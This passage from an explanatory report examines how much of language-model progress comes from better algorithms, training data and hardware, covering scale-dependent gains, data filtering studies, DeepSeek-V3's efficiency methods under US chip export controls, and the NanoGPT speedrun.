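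Developers who train small models have gained far less from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that ten years of Moore's law would bring. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes a similar comparison using the first version's figures. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold for developers who kept increasing their compute, but would have risen only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of the 155-fold gain would still have come from the Transformer.

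Better ideas replaced a great deal of compute, but most of the saving went to developers who were also buying far more compute. The same ideas would have saved much less if training budgets had stayed at their 2012 level.

### Why the rate depends on the comparison

Suppose a laboratory trains a new model every year with more compute but always uses the same method, a modern Transformer with mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's parts. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the method's efficiency would appear to improve by about 63% a year if the laboratory compared its models with LSTMs. If it compared them with dense Transformers, which use the whole network for every token, the efficiency gain would stay at a factor of 2, so the rate of progress would be zero.

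The 63% comes entirely from the difference in slope between the two scaling curves, which have exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its gain over the LSTM by about 2.4, so a gain that grows 63% a year corresponds to compute growing about 3.5-fold a year.

The difference in slope could also explain part of the steady progress that Ho and colleagues found. Byrnes imagines that developers switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only scaled them up. An equation with one exponent for both designs would underestimate the benefit of scaling a Transformer, so some of the gains in later years would be wrongly attributed to better methods. Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, guesses that changes to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer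 and the switch to Chinchilla's rule, have been worth less than a factor of 10. That would be around 30% a year, not counting better data, longer texts or more efficient use of hardware.

The gain over LSTMs is still a reasonable measure of what the field achieved between 2012 and 2023. But a laboratory that already uses Transformers will learn little from it about how fast its own methods are improving.

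### Small runs and a long extrapolation

The largest Transformers in these experiments used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, estimated from their size and the amount of training text. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. Epoch AI's newsletter calls this extrapolation heroic and notes that the slopes might change at larger scales. The 2023 budget comes from a trend through many notable models and is far below the largest runs of the time. Ho and colleagues assume about 10²⁵ FLOP for a frontier model. If the slopes hold, the biggest developers gained much more than 3,360-fold.

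Over such a distance, small changes in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents 25% smaller or larger, a change of only about 0.006. When they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept the coefficient A fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The second test is less informative because changing the exponents with A fixed also changes the losses at the scales they had measured. In both tests, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

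The LSTM's exponent is probably the weakest part of the estimate, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and few did the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both and found that two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer LSTMs, but they could not rule out that better settings would make the LSTM's curve steeper. However, they trained on passages of only 128 tokens, and longer passages might favour the Transformer more. They also cite a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol that found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs, which makes it less likely that the difference comes from one team's choice of settings.

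They ran no experiments on training data, though it may have mattered as much as any design they tested. Loss is a poor way to compare datasets because some texts are easier to predict than others.

The estimate for mixture of experts is also in dispute. Gundlach and colleagues set it at a constant factor of 2, based on several papers that compared these models with dense ones. Forethought points to two papers on scaling laws that found larger gains, 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. Both found that the gain grows with compute, but their estimates are hard to reconcile because the larger gain appears at the smaller scale. If either is roughly right, scale-dependent changes account for more than 88% of the gain, and comparing new models with dense Transformers would no longer show zero progress.

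Cunningham and colleagues overstate the result when they write that this work shows "conclusively" that a single multiplier for algorithmic efficiency is the wrong model, because the experiments used such small models. The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is good, and a separate calculation for Chinchilla's rule supports the same conclusion. The figure of 3,360 is much less certain.

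### Estimates for the whole of training

Loss leaves out the later stages of training, so researchers at Epoch AI also measured progress through benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. Because few benchmarks stay useful for long, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A statistical model assigns each AI model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty, so two AI models can be compared even if they share no benchmarks.

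The Epoch team then estimated how much extra compute increases capability when the method stays the same, using three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which came in several sizes trained with a similar method. On average, the compute needed for a given capability fell about 6-fold a year. At constant compute, better methods and data would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year, a little more than half of the 0.55 units by which the best models improved.

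The result depends heavily on which Llama models serve as the reference. The first two generations give yearly gains of 5-fold and 4-fold, while Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, because extra compute improved its scores less. The full range is 1-fold to 50-fold. The central estimate rose to 9-fold when the team looked at the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models. These figures all assume that the gains do not depend on scale.

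Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study of language models, reviewed the evidence again in February 2026. His best guess for the gain across all of training, including the stages after pretraining, was about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 50. One of his reasons was that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. He also cited an estimate that early reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, brought a gain of about 10-fold on some science and mathematics tests.

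*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The analysis tracks the least compute that any model has used to reach each level of capability, then averages the trends using subjective weights. This measures how quickly the compute needed to repeat an existing result falls. Developers who are catching up can train on the outputs of a stronger model, and estimates of their training compute usually leave out the compute used for that stronger model.

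| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining loss at 2023 scale, compared with LSTMs | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.4 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark performance | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best guess for all of training | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Cost of catching up | 60 | |

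The range for Gundlach and colleagues reflects only the 25% change in the exponent gap, with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, so it understates the uncertainty. The two lower estimates cover pretraining loss, while the higher ones also include gains from later training and from data chosen to improve performance on particular tasks.

Ho finds his own figure of a 10-fold efficiency gain per year puzzling. Almost six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so at that rate the newer model should be about a million times more efficient. Yet the two have fairly similar designs. He suspects that much of the difference comes from better training data, and that some arose because changes such as the Transformer and Chinchilla's rule became more valuable as developers used more compute.

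## Training data from 2019 to 2025: better text or better models?

Ho suspects that better data explains much of the progress, and Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open models, argues this more forcefully. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (Millidge, 2025), he objects to forecasts that divide AI progress into compute and "algorithmic progress", because the second term covers everything except compute. He would count data separately, and he thinks it makes up a large part of the remainder.

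Millidge's main example compares Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. He considers their designs and training methods practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which was larger and much closer to the tasks people test. He also cites the Phi models, small models trained partly on synthetic text (text generated by another model). Finally, he points to how much AI laboratories spend on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from big laboratories.

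These examples show that data matters, but they don't measure how much. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on more text than Meta used for Llama 2, and more text also means more training compute. Gundlach and colleagues' results don't settle the question either. Some readers inferred that data explained the efficiency gains the study could not account for. One of its coauthors rejected this reading in the discussion of Millidge's essay, because the study measured loss, which has no simple relation to performance on tasks.

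Millidge suggested a direct test: training a 2022 model design and a 2025 one on each year's data, using the same compute. He expected most of the gain to come from the data.

### Old and new models on old and new text

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, and Jerry Han, a college student, published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text. A recipe includes the model's design and its training settings, such as the optimiser, the initial parameter values and the learning rate.

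The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The oldest collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest was UltraFineWeb, which draws on scrapes of the whole web. Its developers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model.

Patel and Han used five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget, they varied the model's size to find the division of compute between parameters and text that gave the lowest loss on held-out text from the same collection. All the models used the same tokens and passage length.

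Loss is not a fair way to compare one collection of training text with another, because a model learns the subjects and style of the text it was trained on. A test on pages linked from Reddit would favour OpenWebText, and a test on educational pages would favour a collection selected for educational value. Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the model and keeping the source of text the same. The problem does affect OpenAI's loss on its own code, which Cotra and Denain analysed, because training data more like that code would lower the loss even without a better method.

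Patel and Han scored their models with OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. They then calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or text collection needed to match the older one's score. At the 10¹⁹ FLOP budget, better text gave a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year | Error range for the yearly gain |
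|---|---|---|---|
| Better text | 12.0 | 1.51 | 1.45 to 1.57 |
| Better recipes | 3.7 | 1.24 | 1.19 to 1.29 |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |

The total of 15 comes from compounding the yearly rate over six years. It is only a third of the 44-fold gain from multiplying 12.0 and 3.7, so the gains in compute overlap a good deal, as they did when Gundlach and colleagues combined several changes to the Transformer. Patel and Han still describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a model effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in test scores across all 49 combinations.

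This overlap makes it harder to divide the credit between better text and better recipes. If text is credited with its full 12-fold gain, recipes add only a factor of about 1.25. If recipes are credited with their full 3.7-fold gain, text adds a factor of about 4, which is nearly equal. Text contributes more in both cases, but its lead could be much smaller than the gap between 12 and 3.7.

The measurements were also noisy. The later GPT-NeoX recipe scored worse than GPT-2 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, although it had a lower loss on a collection of educational text. Patel and Han could not try every training setting, and they think the true uncertainty about the recipes is larger than their error range.

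Byrnes had earlier made a fairly similar guess in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He considers nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, about 600 times less than GPT-2's estimated $43,000. Byrnes suggests that better data might account for a factor of 8, cheaper hardware for 6, better learning methods for 5 and more efficient use of the hardware for 2.5. He chose these rough guesses to show that the total was plausible.

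### How the results might change with scale

Frontier laboratories use tens of millions of times as much compute as Patel and Han used in their largest runs. Patel and Han think the main value of model research may have been to make such large runs possible. Some changes keep training stable as models grow, and others reduce the memory or computation needed for long texts, but small models gain little from either.

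The experiment's design also excludes the two improvements that mattered most in Gundlach and colleagues' estimates. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the results do not include the gain over LSTMs. Patel and Han also found a good balance between parameters and text for every recipe, which gave the old recipes the benefit of Chinchilla's rule.

Filtering, by contrast, may become less useful as compute grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared unfiltered web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept only 2.1% of the text. The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute, but the best with enough compute and models of at least 330 million parameters.

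Large models could even learn from text that looks worthless. Mohri and colleagues added web documents whose words they had shuffled. This made the smallest models worse but eventually improved a model with 330 million parameters. The shuffled documents still showed which words tend to appear together, and a large enough model could apparently use this information without getting worse at handling normal text.

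Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all the text in a 240-trillion-token archive would start to work better than training on a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ FLOP, some 2,000 times the compute of the largest pretraining run they knew of. Filtering should therefore remain useful for now. The estimate is a long extrapolation from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, and it assumes dense Transformers and no synthetic text.

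Very strict filters cause problems much earlier, because they leave so little text that the model has to read it many times. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), models trained only on the top quality tier got worse beyond about 10²¹ FLOP, while adding lower tiers, with each text labeled by quality, helped throughout. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that when good text was scarce, loosening the filter worked better than repeating the best text. But repetition can work if developers adjust the training. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), repeated filtered text beat the larger collection it came from after the researchers changed weight decay, a setting that discourages large parameter values.

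The size of a collection matters more in larger runs. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply. A run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the 2023 budget in Gundlach and colleagues' study, needs about 210 billion and would have to go through OpenWebText 23 times. Patel and Han's experiment therefore reflects the higher quality of newer collections but very little of the benefit of their larger size. At a larger scale, the gain from filtering would probably shrink and the gain from more text would grow, so the 12-fold figure could be too high or too low for a frontier model.

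### Filters that favour the tests

A filter can raise a model's test scores by selecting training text that resembles the tests. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) studied a common filtering method. Developers train a classifier to distinguish a small set of documents considered good from ordinary web pages, then use it to score every page and keep the highest-scoring ones.

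They trained models with 350 million parameters on pages selected in this way and tested them on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions also part of OLMES. Stricter filtering generally improved the scores but often made the models worse at predicting the "good" documents themselves, sometimes worse than models trained on unfiltered pages. The classifier gives higher ratings to pages unlike ordinary web text, so it rates some of the good documents above others. The higher-rated documents were closer to the test questions.

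The best ARC-Easy scores came from using ARC-Easy itself as the set of good documents. "Better text" therefore partly meant text better suited to the test, though the models may have learned science from pages about it rather than memorised the answers. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) makes the related point that when a model has both high scores and a low training loss, the test questions are probably statistically close to its training text.

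In Patel and Han's results, the Pile did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The Pile combines 22 sources, including scientific papers, computer code, patents and court opinions. Most OLMES questions are in ordinary English, so much of this material probably helped little. Patel and Han expect quite different choices of data to do well on tests of coding or problem solving.

Patel and Han's experiment is good evidence that, for small models on easy tests, better web text saved more compute than better recipes did. It is much weaker evidence for Millidge's broader claim, which also covers synthetic text, expert examples and later stages of training, because the experiment tested none of these.

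### What it takes to make better data

Data work ranges from research on filters to paying experts for examples, and only some of it produces insight that can replace compute. The move from OpenWebText to modern web collections came mostly from research. In the interview *Ryan Greenblatt* (Patel, 2026), Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the move as really an algorithmic improvement. Researchers worked out how to process web pages and which ones to keep, and they could test their ideas on GPUs without paying experts to write new text.

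Filters also take compute to build and run. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* describes how the developers of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, had a model with 70 billion parameters rate 450,000 documents. They trained a small classifier on the ratings and used it to filter 15 trillion tokens. According to the post, this reduced the number of training tokens needed by a factor of roughly eight. If the classifier had 100 million parameters and read every token once, it would have needed about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 300 times as much as one of Patel and Han's largest runs. Many developers can reuse the filtered text, which spreads this compute among them, but a comparison of training runs leaves it out.

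Developers can also replace hand-written filtering rules with compute. *DataRater* (2025) presents a system that learns the value of each piece of text by measuring how training on it affects performance on held-out data. The system saved the most compute on poorly filtered collections such as the Pile.

Synthetic text moves even more of the compute outside the final training run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with only 3% of its training compute. But BERT had to be trained first, so the two models together took 103% of the compute needed for BERT alone. Anyone who already has the larger model does save compute, and the saving grows with each small model trained from it. The example does not show that a laboratory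 could have reached BERT's level from scratch with 3% of the compute.

Expert-written examples depend mainly on human labour outside the research team. Patel argued in the interview that they explain much of the progress in coding and other skilled work. Greenblatt thought that the last two doublings of expert data had made little difference, and that developers had mostly become better at designing training tasks, often with help from AI. He guessed that laboratories spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel replied that oil is only about 1.5% of the world economy, but the economy would stop without it. He has a point, since data's share of spending doesn't measure how well laboratories could manage without it. Neither had a measurement of what would happen if a laboratory lost its expert examples.

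For these reasons, the 12-fold gain from better text should count largely as a gain from research, which includes the experiments and classifiers used to achieve it. Gains from synthetic text should count as saved compute only after subtracting a fair share of the compute used for the model that generated it. Gains from expert examples come largely from paying for human knowledge. Counting all of these gains as "algorithmic progress" will exaggerate how much researchers' insight has replaced compute.

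Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive, Common Crawl, and researchers can improve a fixed stock of text only so much by filtering it more carefully.

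## DeepSeek and other developers with fewer chips

Since October 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions offer a rough test of whether a shortage of computing power pushes researchers towards better ideas. Chinese developers had plenty of skilled researchers but fewer good chips than their American rivals. If insight can replace compute, they should have been able to keep up by training more efficiently.

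The test is far from perfect because nobody can observe what the same developers would have done with more chips. They also never lost access to chips completely, since they could buy weaker versions and rent the best ones abroad. In addition, they could learn from American models.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million training run

The best-known case is V3, a language model that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market as a version of its H100 with slower links between chips. The table gives the GPU-hours and costs from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

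| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total is not what DeepSeek paid for its chips. The total also leaves out salaries, earlier research, and all the experiments on designs, methods and data. Nor does it include the training of another DeepSeek model, from the R1 series, from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

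DeepSeek pretrained V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

### How DeepSeek saved compute

The largest saving came from DeepSeek's version of a sparse mixture of experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 5.5% of them for any one token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and a router picks the eight that score highest for each token. Another expert processes every token. If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the GPUs that hold the others sit idle. Earlier designers discouraged this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds an adjustable number to each expert's score. After each training step, it lowers the number if the expert was overloaded and raises it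 if the expert had too little work.

DeepSeek also compressed the model's attention memory, the numbers that a Transformer stores about each earlier token. With V3's dimensions, ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores 576, about 57 times fewer, and reconstructs what it needs from them. This reduces the cost of running the model much more than the cost of training it.

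The third saving was low-precision arithmetic. Developers commonly train with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits cover a narrow range, so if many numbers share one scale, a single very large value can push the small ones to zero. To prevent this, DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale. DeepSeek also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits when adding up 8-bit products, so it moved the running totals to more precise circuits at regular intervals. In tests on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

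Finally, DeepSeek overlapped communication with computation. V3's experts sit on different machines, so the GPUs constantly exchange data. This exchange took about as long as the computation, so without overlap the GPUs would have spent about half their time waiting. DeepSeek's schedule, DualPipe, pairs two batches of text at different stages of training, so a GPU can compute for one batch while it exchanges data for the other. The team also limited each token to experts on at most four machines and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU for communication.

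Of these four methods, only the sparse experts greatly reduce the number of training operations. Low-precision arithmetic and overlapping let each GPU complete more operations per hour, so a compute-equivalent gain measured in FLOP does not include their benefit.

### Comparing V3 with Llama 3.1

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as V3 or worse. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, 11 times as many as DeepSeek used on its weaker chips.

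Llama 3.1 uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, which is also 11 times as many as V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. Sparse experts can therefore account for nearly all of the difference in GPU-hours. DeepSeek got about as many training operations from an hour on an H800 as Meta got from an hour on an H100. Its low-precision arithmetic and its overlapping of communication with computation seem to have only offset the H800's slower links and the extra communication that experts require.

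This is good evidence that engineers can work around a specific weakness in their hardware. It is weaker evidence that better ideas produced an 11-fold gain, because V3 came out five months later, with different training data and help from R1.

### What the innovations cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) covers some of the research that V3's stated cost leaves out. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and, for each one, added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it. The table gives some examples.

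| Innovation | Compute for published experiments, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| DeepSeek's method for balancing experts | 2.8 × 10²¹ |
| Chinchilla's rule | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek's version of sparse experts | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek's compressed attention memory | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek's training to predict an additional token | 1.7 × 10²³ |

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. About half would have been possible if nobody could use more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half if nobody could use more than eight H100s at a time. Barnett concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

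But the two limits block different innovations. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation, mostly because they rearrange a calculation without changing its result. Researchers often need a large cluster to test them, though, and one method for dividing a model among many GPUs needed hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s. By Barnett's figures, only about 14 of the 36 innovations would fit under both limits.

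Counting innovations also treats them all as equally valuable. The Transformer, which accounts for most of the gain in Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, is well under the GPT-2 limit of about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Chinchilla's rule, the second largest contributor, exceeds that limit by a factor of about 50. V3 used 17 of the innovations, including five that DeepSeek had developed, all of which exceed the limit. The published experiments for those five add up to about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or a sixth of V3's pretraining compute.

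Barnett's figures omit failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and unpublished work, so the real amounts were higher. But researchers with less compute would probably have run smaller tests and stopped unpromising ones sooner. The estimates measure what researchers used when compute was fairly plentiful, which may be much more than they needed.

The compute used to develop new innovations has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If this continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks limits at that level might slow progress, though they would be a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used for frontier models in 2025.

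### Gains that depend on scale

Sanderson and colleagues sorted innovations into "compute-dependent" and "compute-independent", which correspond to scale-dependent and scale-invariant improvements. They used published papers to estimate the gains, then tested some of the methods on small models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The table shows both sets of results.

| Method | Classification | Gain estimated from papers | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
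|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20 to 50 | | |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7 to 11 | | |
| Sparse attention, which skips some earlier tokens | Dependent | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention, which stores less per token | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales numbers inside the network | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
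| FlashAttention, which moves less data within the GPU | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three together | Independent | | 3.48 | 1.80 |

FlashAttention leaves the number of operations unchanged but shortened training time by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the largest gains depend on compute, while other improvements help even small models. By this reasoning, chip controls can slow a country's progress but can't stop it. Laboratories with many chips keep an advantage in both kinds of improvement, because they can also test more of the ideas that work at small scale.

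The experiments support this only weakly. The combined gain from the three supposedly scale-invariant methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The results for the larger model are also inconsistent. Sparse attention and multi-query attention both reached a lower loss than the baseline within the same number of steps, which by the study's definition should mean a gain of at least 1. The upper estimate of 11 for mixture of experts is the ratio of Llama 3.1's GPU-hours to V3's, so it also includes the effects of every other difference between the two models.

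The classification of mixture of experts is more plausible, because other studies also found that its gain grows with scale. DeepSeek's biggest saving therefore came from a method that suits large training runs, and DeepSeek had enough GPUs to use it. Even so, its chief executive said in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

### Catching up with existing models

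DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched models that other companies had already built. Matching an existing model is easier than reaching a new level first, partly because methods spread. DeepSeek took 12 of the 17 innovations that Barnett found in V3 from other groups. Reaching a capability later also takes less compute, even without any other advantage. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer that reaches it seven months later needs only about half as much, and if it falls tenfold a year, about a quarter.

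Epoch AI has found that Chinese models have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It also found that the best models whose parameters anyone can download, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap shrank to 6% in June 2026, from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year.

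The gap between Chinese and American models varies with the test. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It ranked third on a broad index of model performance (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). But it scored 32.2% on a British and American government test of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the analyst Chris McGuire estimates the overall lag at six to eight months.

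Chinese developers have also trained on the outputs of stronger models, a technique called distillation. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it suspected were for distillation, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu among the companies responsible. The source is 陳 (2026), *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*, a Taiwanese summary of Reuters reporting. Moonshot has denied that its K3 model owes its performance to distillation and credits original changes to the model's design.

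McGuire argues that distillation replaces only part of the training process, and that Chinese developers still rely heavily on American chips for the rest. He cites a White House statement that Moonshot trained K3 on banned chips in Thailand. If the accusations are right, K3's performance is poor evidence that insight can replace compute, because Moonshot had both advanced chips and the results of other companies' training.

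### Tighter limits in November 2026

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to limit Chinese companies' access to American chips through data centres abroad. Suppliers now need a licence to provide American chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). DeepSeek trained V3 on nearly three times as many GPUs.

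Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, but expects the interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes this to people familiar with the matter. 陳 adds that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027, because computing power inside China could not make up for the loss.

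Ahmed (2026) suggests in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. This forecast comes from unnamed people and concerns a complete loss of access, and Moonshot is already renting more capacity in Europe. Still, Moonshot has had strong reasons for years to look for ways to use less computing power, and it apparently does not expect better methods to make up for the missing chips.

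The Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) has responded to scarcity in both ways. It missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, according to The Business Times. The new chip rule could delay the model into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three to four times as large. If so, Z.ai found a way to save substantial computing power while it waited, but it still wants to train the larger model.

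Scarcity probably directed more effort towards efficiency, and DeepSeek's work on communication between GPUs is the clearest example. There is less reason to think scarcity produced the most valuable ideas. Researchers at Google had used sparse experts in language models by 2017, well before the chip controls and with no comparable shortage. Better methods don't remove the need for chips, because a method that gets more out of every GPU also makes each additional GPU more useful.

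Moonshot's forecast can't be used to measure how well researchers can replace experiments, because losing overseas chips would reduce the compute for final training runs as well as for experiments, and the reports don't give the size of either loss. Separating the two losses requires records of staff and experiment compute over several years. Whitfill and Wu assembled such records for four laboratories, including DeepSeek.

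## The NanoGPT speedrun: research on a small fixed task

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Each record builds on the code of the last one, so ideas accumulate while the hardware stays nearly fixed.

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), by the contest's founder, sets out the rules. The model must reach a loss of 3.28, a perplexity of about 27, on held-out text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The target comes from Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, which took 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens. Contestants may change almost anything except the stream of text. Because results vary from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show that their result is not due to luck.

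### From 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds

The record reached three minutes in January 2025 and stayed there until July. It then fell by another 20% in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. In *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, the AI evaluator METR (2026) counts 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the time was about 86 seconds. Wang (2026) reports that in June an automated research system from the company Recursive lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. By late October it was 39.9 seconds, and in *N-gram hinted language modeling* Brunborg (2026) announced a method that cut it to 6.7 seconds, about 400 times as fast as Karpathy's run.

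The table shows the five largest gains among the first 20 records, together with Brunborg's.

| Date | Main change | Time before and after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Better learning rate, rotary encoding of word positions | 45 to 31.4 minutes | 30% |
| October 2024 | Muon optimiser | 31.4 to 24.9 minutes | 21% |
| October 2024 | Several known changes to the Transformer's design | 22.3 to 15.2 minutes | 32% |
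| November 2024 | Extra shortcuts between layers, a cap on output scores | 10.8 to 8.2 minutes | 24% |
| November 2024 | FlexAttention | 7.2 to 5.03 minutes | 30% |
| October 2026 | Retrieved hints about short token sequences | 39.9 to 6.7 seconds | 83% |

An optimiser decides how to adjust the parameters after each batch of text. Most of them sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices, and the raw adjustment to a matrix tends to be strong in a few directions and weak in the others. Muon evens these out. An exact calculation would be too slow, so Muon applies a short formula five times. If s is the strength of a direction, each step replaces it with

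3.4445·s − 4.775·s³ + 2.0315·s⁵

A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one step and 0.99 after two, and later steps keep it between roughly 0.7 and 1.1. Jordan reports that Muon needs about a third less text than the usual optimiser and adds less than 2% to the running time.

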